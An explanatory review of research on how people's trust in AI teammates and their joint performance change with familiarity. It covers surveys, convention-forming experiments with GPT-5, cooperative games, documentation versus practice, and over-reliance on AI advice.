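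People can trust a faulty system if its faults are predictable. Suppose a planning system always allows too little time for unloading at one depot. A dispatcher who knows this adds 20 minutes and can rely on the rest of the plan. A system that made fewer mistakes, but in different places each day, would be harder to work with because the dispatcher would have to check everything. Language models may be more like the second system, particularly if their developers keep updating them.

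The logistics study relies on experienced users' recollections. Their current feelings about the planner probably affect how they remember trusting it years ago. The study would also miss anyone who gave up on the planner and left. Both problems could make trust appear to have grown more steadily than it did.

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Hasn’t Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture*, avoided part of this problem by interviewing 15 members of a remote software organisation in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out, and ten of them again in 2025. In 2023 the participants imagined AI as an intelligent coordinator that would clarify projects and track progress. By 2025 they mostly used it to speed up their own coding, writing and documentation. They had also become more comfortable with colleagues who used AI, though they still worried about misuse and a lack of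 transparency.

Their hopes for AI therefore shrank while their acceptance of it grew, and answers to a question about "trust" could have reflected either change. Xiao and colleagues chose an organisation of early adopters and enthusiasts, whose hopes had more room to fall than most people's. The researchers also asked about AI in general, and the participants mainly used it as a tool, so we can learn little from the interviews about attitudes to an AI with its own role in a team.

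### Using AI more while trusting it less

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff at a German university campus three times over six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% in the first wave to 95.7% in the third. On harder problems, participants were less confident that they could prove an AI's solution correct, but they remained confident that it was correct. On the most complex problem, the share who believed they had the right answer was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who actually did.

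These people were using AI more while feeling less able to check it. This is worse for calibration than losing trust in its answers, because people who can't check an answer are unlikely to discover that they trusted it too much.

The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left or joined during the study. Daily use rose from 11 of 21 people to 22 of 23, but keener users may have been more willing to answer the third survey. The researchers ran no significance tests. Reported accuracy falls across the four test problems, from 95.2% to 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8%, but these figures may also mix different sets of people, because the first three fit a group of 21 and the last fits a group of 23.

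Large surveys have the same difficulty because each one draws a new set of respondents. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, use of AI tools rose while trust in their accuracy fell, but this doesn't show that programmers lost trust as they gained experience. Overall trust could have fallen without any individual programmer's trust falling.

The overall trust rate can mislead, as an invented example shows. Last year a company had 100 AI users, and 40 of them trusted the AI. This year 45 of them trust it. Another 50 people have started using it because their manager told them to, and only five of them trust it. Overall trust has fallen from 40% to 33% (50 out of 150), although it rose from 40% to 45% among the original users.

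Newcomers probably can't explain the whole decline in programmers' trust, from 40% to 29%. Even if none of the newcomers who raised the share using or planning to use AI from 76% to 84% trusted the tools, trust would have fallen only to about 36% (0.40 × 76/84). This assumes that only people who used or planned to use AI answered the trust question, and that the original 76% kept their opinions. The other seven points would have to come from programmers who changed their minds, from differences between the two years' respondents, or from differences in the tools they were judging.

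The AI also changes between surveys, and so does the work people give it. In a hypothetical example, a programmer gives an AI 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones in the first year. It gets 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, so its overall success rate is 90.5%. The next year's model gets 98% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones right. Because it is better, the programmer now gives it 50 of each, and its overall success rate drops to 84%. The programmer sees the AI fail more often and may trust it less, although it has improved at both kinds of task.

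The answer options can also change, as they did in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, so the headline figures for consecutive years may not be comparable.

Repeated surveys are still useful for tracking how a whole profession feels about the tools it has at the time. To learn how experience changes trust, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions, record which AI they are using and for what, and measure how well it performs. To learn whether a bias against AI fades, they also need a comparison group with human partners. The table shows which of these features the evidence has.

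| Evidence | Period | Same people throughout? | Same AI throughout? | Human partners for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Three sessions, at least a day apart | Yes | Yes, but a hidden person played it | Yes |
| Guo | Three rounds in one visit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Out of sync* | Five weeks | Yes | No, the researchers revised it | No |
| Kahr and colleagues | Several years | Yes, but from memory | One planning system | No |
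| Xiao and colleagues | Two years | Ten of 15 | No | No |
| Hümmer and colleagues | Six months | Only some | Not controlled | No |
| Stack Overflow | Yearly | No | No | No |

No study in the table combines a real AI teammate, several weeks of work and a comparison with human teammates. Only two experiments included human partners, and both were short. Researchers therefore have evidence that the gap between AI and human teammates can narrow within a few sessions, but hardly any on what happens to it over months.

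### What decides the direction

The studies broadly fit the updating rule, under which trust moves towards the AI's actual performance. Trust in Alice, which performed reliably, started low and rose. Users of Dzindolet and colleagues' aid began with a favourable view of it and lost that view as they saw it make errors. A rise or fall in trust isn't good or bad in itself, because a fall can improve calibration. The decline that Schmutz and colleagues link to worse teamwork does harm if it goes too far, as it did when people ignored an aid that performed better than they did.

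Whether trust rises or falls also depends on which attitude researchers measure. In Guo's experiment, the robot's competence score fell from 6.19 to 5.81 over the visit, while its benevolence score rose from 3.36 to 4.99. The drop in competence was too small to be certain, but the two scores clearly moved in opposite directions during the second round. Participants initially thought the robot was about as capable as a human but much less caring, so almost any friendly behaviour could improve their view of its goodwill, while a mistake could hardly improve their view of its skill.

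This may help explain the difference Glikson and Woolley found between robots and software. People who meet a robot may expect little warmth and be pleasantly surprised, while people who use software may expect accuracy and be disappointed. If so, having a body matters less than what people expect beforehand and which expectation researchers ask about. Lockey and colleagues observed that some studies equated trust with liking, which makes this explanation more plausible, but none of these studies tested it. An experiment could test it by measuring both trust and liking towards the same AI, with and without a robot body.

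Trust also depends on what people notice about the AI's performance, which may differ from the performance itself. Lockey and colleagues describe a street game in which teams often ignored entirely accurate automated advice, although the organisers had told them that following it was vital. The students in Nixon and colleagues' study responded to how much Alex wrote. The writers in Park and colleagues' study grew more trusting without learning whether the model was right. Trust can therefore rise or fall for a long time without getting closer to the level the AI's performance warrants, particularly when nobody finds out how a task turned out.

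A manager can influence how much people trust an AI teammate at first. Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude from their review that trust in an AI teammate comes partly from what people see it do and partly from social influences, including how the team introduces it. If a manager presents an agent as flawless, trust will start to decline after the first serious error. If colleagues learn from the start that the agent catches about nine in ten faults, and which kind it tends to miss, their trust will still dip after an error, but there is no reason to expect it to rise or fall on average. The logistics experts had reached a similar position after years of use, trusting a planner whose faults they could describe.

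## What does familiarity fail to repair in the team's work?

By the third session of the spacecraft task, participants rated Alice about as highly as a human, but the estimated gap in rings passed between their crews and all-human crews had more than doubled. Thinking better of a partner does not by itself help people understand its messages, predict its next move or catch its mistakes. Experiments that measured these skills directly found problems that lasted through a lot of practice.

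### Why mixed pairs don't develop a shorthand

Colleagues who work together long enough develop a shorthand. A phrase like "the Tuesday problem" means nothing to a newcomer, but it saves the rest of the team a paragraph of explanation. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the shared knowledge behind such phrases as common ground, meaning what both partners know and know that they share.

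Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people build common ground, by having one person describe unfamiliar figures to another over several rounds. The speaker starts with a rough description, and the listener either shows that they have understood or asks for more. Once both accept a phrase, they reuse it and drop the words they no longer need. Over the rounds, descriptions get shorter and there are fewer misunderstandings.

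*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also happens when one partner is an AI. In the first experiment, 109 students played 50 rounds with one partner, either another student or OpenAI's GPT-5, without being told which. Both players saw the same ten tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. One player described a marked figure in writing, and the other tried to pick it out. After each round, both saw the marked figure and the one picked, then swapped roles. Each figure was marked once in every block of ten rounds. The researchers also had copies of GPT-5 play with each other.

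| Pair | Correct, first block | Correct, last block | Words per description, first block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | between 20 and 58 | 30 |

The mixed pairs improved, but no faster than the human pairs, so the gap between them was 27 percentage points in the first block and still about 23 in the last. The mixed pairs were also using five times as many words. Outcome feedback, which helps people learn how reliable an AI is, did not close the gap.

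One reason may be that people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. When two people played, 68% of their descriptions were analogies, such as calling a figure an ice skater. When two copies of GPT-5 played, only 5% of the descriptions were analogies, and the rest mostly listed triangles and angles. GPT-5 also had no reason to be brief, whereas typing takes people time. People reused more of a description's wording if it had worked last time, but GPT-5 did not when it was describing figures for a human.

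In a second experiment, with 142 participants, the researchers tried to remove these differences by instructing GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 wrote about as briefly as human pairs, and GPT-5 reused wording that had worked. Their accuracy was slightly higher than with the original instructions (P = 0.04) but still well below that of human pairs (P < 0.001). Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well together.

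Jones, Lombardi and colleagues conclude that partners need to see the figures in a similar way before they can agree on names for them. If GPT-5 writes "leaping dancer" and its partner sees the dancer in a different figure, a shorter message makes the confusion worse. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers ruled out message length as the cause but did not measure how each player saw the figures.

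People's attitudes probably played a smaller part. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding if they believed their partner was an AI. But in the second experiment, 59% of the people who played with the more humanlike GPT-5 thought it was a person, and their pairs still fell short.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a human-AI pair can get worse with practice. Over four rounds, a director described 12 similar baskets, one at a time, to a matcher who had to put them in the same order. The two could discuss each basket freely by text and kept the same roles throughout. Human pairs started at 80% correct and finished above 90%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, the pair started at 85% and then lost about 15 percentage points a round. When a person directed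 GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and did not improve.

The transcripts show why the pairs with an AI director got worse. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it kept introducing new words for baskets its partner already knew. Some people asked clarifying questions at first and then gave up. Judged by the first round alone, the AI would have seemed at least as good a director as a human.

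Participants rated human partners between 4.25 and 4.88 out of 5 for capability, helpfulness and adaptability, and AI partners below 3. The AI was a worse partner, so these low ratings are not evidence of bias.

Zeng and colleagues also found that pairs of GPT-5.2 got worse over time, whereas Jones, Lombardi and colleagues found that pairs of GPT-5 became almost perfect. Some of the difference may come from Zeng and colleagues turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning so that it would respond quickly. In a few extra games with reasoning turned on, pairs got 92% to 100% right in the last round, compared with 77% in the main experiment. Zeng and colleagues did not repeat the human-AI games with reasoning on. Newer models may also settle on a shorthand with people more easily, so the two studies describe particular models from late 2025 better than they describe AI in general.

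### A stronger player and a weaker team

Joint work can suffer even when the AI is better at the task than the person it replaces. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) tested this with a cooperative Nintendo console game in which players have one minute to gather ingredients for a recipe. The article appeared in July 2025, but they planned the experiment in 2019. The AI in the experiment was the game's built-in computer player, which has little in common with a language model.

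As Kogut described the experiment to Harvard Business Review in 2024, the researchers first had everyone play alone. The AI averaged 7.5 ingredients a round and people averaged 6.4, and only 3% of people beat it. Then 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds. Two teams at a time shared a screen, forming a small "firm" whose members had to avoid running into one another. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the AI.

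In the next round, teams with an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both people. The shortfall halved over the following four rounds and disappeared in the last one. Practice therefore seems to have restored the teams' output within six minutes of play, although a single round is weak evidence of a full recovery.

Catching up with the human teams was also a modest achievement. The solo scores add up to 13.9 ingredients for a person and the AI, and 12.8 for two people, so the teams with the AI might have been expected to collect about 9% more. They only matched the human teams, so they were still wasting the AI's extra skill. The sum is a rough standard because players on a crowded screen get in each other's way, but a well-coordinated team would solve that problem.

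According to Columbia Business School, players in teams with an AI were worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into each other more. All-human teams that shared a screen with a team that had received an AI also scored lower in the first round after the change. Kogut said this drop accounted for as much of the firm's loss as the drop in the team with the AI.

The comparison teams kept their original members, so some of the loss may have come from losing a familiar partner rather than from gaining an AI. Kogut points to the spillover to the neighbouring team as a sign that the AI had a further effect, but a new human who moved unpredictably might also have disrupted that team. A comparison group that received a new human partner would show how much of the loss was due to the AI.

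Low- and medium-skilled teams lost the most after gaining an AI, while teams of highly skilled players collected slightly more. Kogut suggests that firms should first pair AI with their best workers, whose routines seem able to accommodate it.

Performance improved, but participants reported more suspicion of the AI after playing with it, and 84% preferred their human teammates, even though everyone on the team earned a bonus for doing well. The spacecraft task showed the reverse pattern, so a manager who measured only attitudes or only performance would have misread both teams.

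### Later experiments with language models

An AI can also affect how human teammates treat each other. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI changed human teammates' shared language, what they paid attention to and how close they felt as a group. These effects appeared with AI of different quality, so a more accurate AI would not necessarily remove them.

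An AI teammate can also affect a discussion when people don't recognise it as an AI. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, had 905 people hold text discussions in groups of three, some of which included one or two AI members. Participants were not told this and were poor at detecting the AI. An AI instructed to challenge others lowered the quality of the discussion and made people feel less safe speaking up. An encouraging AI improved the discussion without changing how safe people felt. Improving people's attitudes to AI would not have helped here, because they were reacting to how a teammate behaved and often didn't know it was an AI.

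*Teaming Up with Artificial Agents in Non-routine Analytical Tasks* (Cominelli, Galatolo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in a real escape room in 2024. Teams of three had 25 minutes to solve four puzzles, and in 57 of the 77 teams one member was ChatGPT-4, which spoke through a plain computer, an on-screen avatar or a humanoid robot. Of the all-human teams, 85% escaped, compared with 67% of the mixed teams. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the published counts give a P value of about 0.12.

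The mixed teams made fewer errors per completed puzzle (3.8 against 7.3, P = 0.05) and solved the first puzzle, which was about language, much faster (249 seconds against 400). That advantage shrank in the later puzzles. Some mixed teams finished very quickly and others got stuck, and the researchers think this difference may depend on how well each team coordinated with ChatGPT. Each team played only once, and ChatGPT answered only when a player chose to speak to it, so it was closer to a tool than to an AI teammate.

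AI can help teamwork when people ask it for ideas. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and Ayoubi report a field experiment in which research staff stopped favouring technical proposals and commercial staff stopped favouring commercial ones when they used AI. The staff also reported more positive emotions. These results may differ so much from those of the video game because asking a chatbot for ideas requires much less coordination than sharing a screen with a partner that moves by itself.

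### What practice teaches and what documentation teaches

People can learn about a new AI teammate by working with it or by reading about it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared these two methods in a study of 60 people who played a surveillance game. A person and an AI each flew an aircraft over a map, identifying targets and the weapons some carried. Identifying a weapon meant flying close enough to be shot at. The AI's aircraft could take more damage, so it made sense to send it to the dangerous places.

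Twenty participants read a six-page document on how the agent chose its path, what it was good and bad at, and how it made decisions. Another twenty played a practice round with the agent. The remaining twenty learned only how to give it commands and practised without it. All sixty then played four rounds with the agent.

The average scores were almost identical:

| Preparation | Average score | Standard deviation |
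|---|---|---|
| Document | 1,287 | 140 |
| Practice round with the agent | 1,295 | 253 |
| Neither | 1,275 | 236 |

With groups this small, a difference would have to exceed about 135 points to be significant, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit from either method. Both prepared groups were quicker to send the agent after the weapons, but the unprepared group eventually worked out the same plan, and by the last two rounds the three groups played similarly. Preparation mainly saved time that people would otherwise have spent discovering the agent's strengths during the mission.

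The document and the practice round also taught different things. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent run by itself, because they had already seen what happened when they did. They described its behaviour well but knew less about the reasons for it. In a quiz after five rounds together, 89% of them correctly predicted its path, but only 47% knew whether it would head for one nearby target or a distant cluster, which is no better than guessing between the two.

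Readers of the document understood the agent's internal rules better, and 60% of them answered the question about the cluster correctly. But eight said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. Many also took the advice about the agent's toughness too far and gave it all the dangerous work. The agent couldn't identify every weapon in time alone, so these players earned safe scores of around 1,300 and missed the large bonus for finishing early.

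Working with an agent teaches people what it usually does, but they may never see the unusual cases in which its rule produces unexpected behavior. The agent in this game, for example, switched to a crowded quarter of the map only if that quarter had at least seven more unknown targets than the next. Few players could infer such a threshold from watching. Even after reading the rule, only 45% of people answered correctly when the quiz asked about a difference of six. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and time to experiment.

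### The preferred partner need not be the best one

Two studies of cooperative games suggest that people often don't choose AI teammates by results, so their growing preference for an agent is not a reliable sign that the team is working well.

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, a person and an AI caught moving targets worth different numbers of points, and their scores counted together. The researchers built five agents. One, called Ignorant, chased the most valuable targets regardless of what the person was doing. The other four followed the same basic plan with an added rule to make them more considerate, such as keeping to a different area or leaving alone a target the person was already chasing.

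When there were few targets, teams with the Ignorant agent scored highest. Yet when people chose between two agents they had played with, they picked Ignorant in only 20% of the comparisons that included it. The gap between the person's score and the agent's predicted these choices, but neither score alone did. People preferred agents that left them a fair share of the points, and when targets were scarce they disliked agents that took the ones they were chasing.

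Designers could accommodate this preference with little or no loss in performance. An agent called Omit came a close second to Ignorant when targets were scarce, and its teams scored slightly higher than Ignorant's when targets were plentiful, though the difference was not significant. People chose Omit in 65% and 62% of its pairings. But when asked which agent works best, users may name the one they find considerate.

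Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, found a similar mismatch in a study of 241 people and the card game Hanabi. Players cooperate to lay cards in order, but each sees only the other players' cards and can give only a few kinds of hint. The score only weakly predicted which AI teammates people preferred, although players had few other things to judge a partner by. The variety of an agent's moves, how often it made clearly good or bad moves, and how well it played with other AI agents were better predictors. The researchers suggest that agents should avoid moves that merely look irrational to a human, which is a different aim from winning.

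A flat score can also obscure what each partner contributes. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes a cooking game in which pairs of people improved from one episode to the next but human-AI pairs did not. The AI could do most of the cooking alone, so there was little room to improve. People tended to leave the onions to the AI and deliver the finished dishes. A team like this may perform well even as its human member becomes less necessary.

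### When comfort grows faster than reliability

People over-rely on an AI when they accept its advice even though it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject advice that is right. Familiarity can lead to over-reliance, because people who are used to an AI may check it less often although it makes as many mistakes as before.

Trust can rise without the AI improving. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people's trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same. Their behaviour changed too, including how much they smiled. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it with each session, whether or not it adapted to them, and they told it more about themselves.

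People may have started with too little trust in the AI, so neither result proves that they came to trust it too much. Counting how often people accept the AI's mistakes would be a better test.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped people's decisions by their most recent rating of their trust in the AI. Over-reliance was highest at ratings of 9 or 10, and under-reliance was highest at ratings below 5. The correlation between trust and over-reliance was between 0.50 and 0.78, depending on the task. So a team whose trust rises from 3 to 9 will probably go from relying on the AI too little to relying on it too much.

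A rising trust score can hide this. In a hypothetical example, an AI gives a user 100 recommendations on yes-or-no questions in each session, and 80 of them are right.

| Measure | First session | Tenth session |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 6 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 80 |

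The user now accepts 80% of the AI's mistakes, up from 30%, and gets exactly the score that accepting everything would give, so they no longer add anything to the AI's work. A manager could miss this because everything they would normally look at has improved. The user even seems well calibrated, since a trust rating of 8 out of 10 matches an AI that is right 80% of the time.

Familiarity can lead to worse decisions when conditions change. Suppose the AI moves to a harder job and gets only 60 of 100 answers right. With the habits of the first session, the user would accept 45 of the 60 right answers and reject 28 of the 40 wrong ones, making 73 correct decisions. With the habits of the tenth session, they would accept 57 of the right answers but reject only 8 of the wrong ones, making 65 correct decisions.

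Direct evidence of this pattern over weeks is scarce. The closest study here is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), in which people discussed possible misinformation with an AI over a month. Their rate of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. Their questioning of it rose and then fell slightly, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. People did better while the AI was helping them, but their own reasoning did not measurably improve. The agreement figures combine agreement with the AI's correct claims and with its mistakes, so they show growing deference but not necessarily growing over-reliance.

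Shorter studies suggest how checking might decline. Park and colleagues found that essay writers who lost confidence in their own ability were more likely to edit passively, while those who regained it spent more effort reviewing the model's text. Hümmer and colleagues found that by their third survey, people used AI most often for difficult tasks (74%, against 57% for simple ones), and that they felt least able to check its answers on harder problems.

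Without outcome feedback, more experience may not help. In a study by Jones and colleagues, an always-wrong adviser persuaded people as well as an always-right one. They point out that much everyday use of AI probably takes place under the same conditions, on subjects people don't know well and with nobody to tell them the answer.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions. Meanwhile, someone on the team can insert a few known errors into the AI's work each month and count how many the others catch. If the number falls while satisfaction with the AI rises, people are probably checking less.
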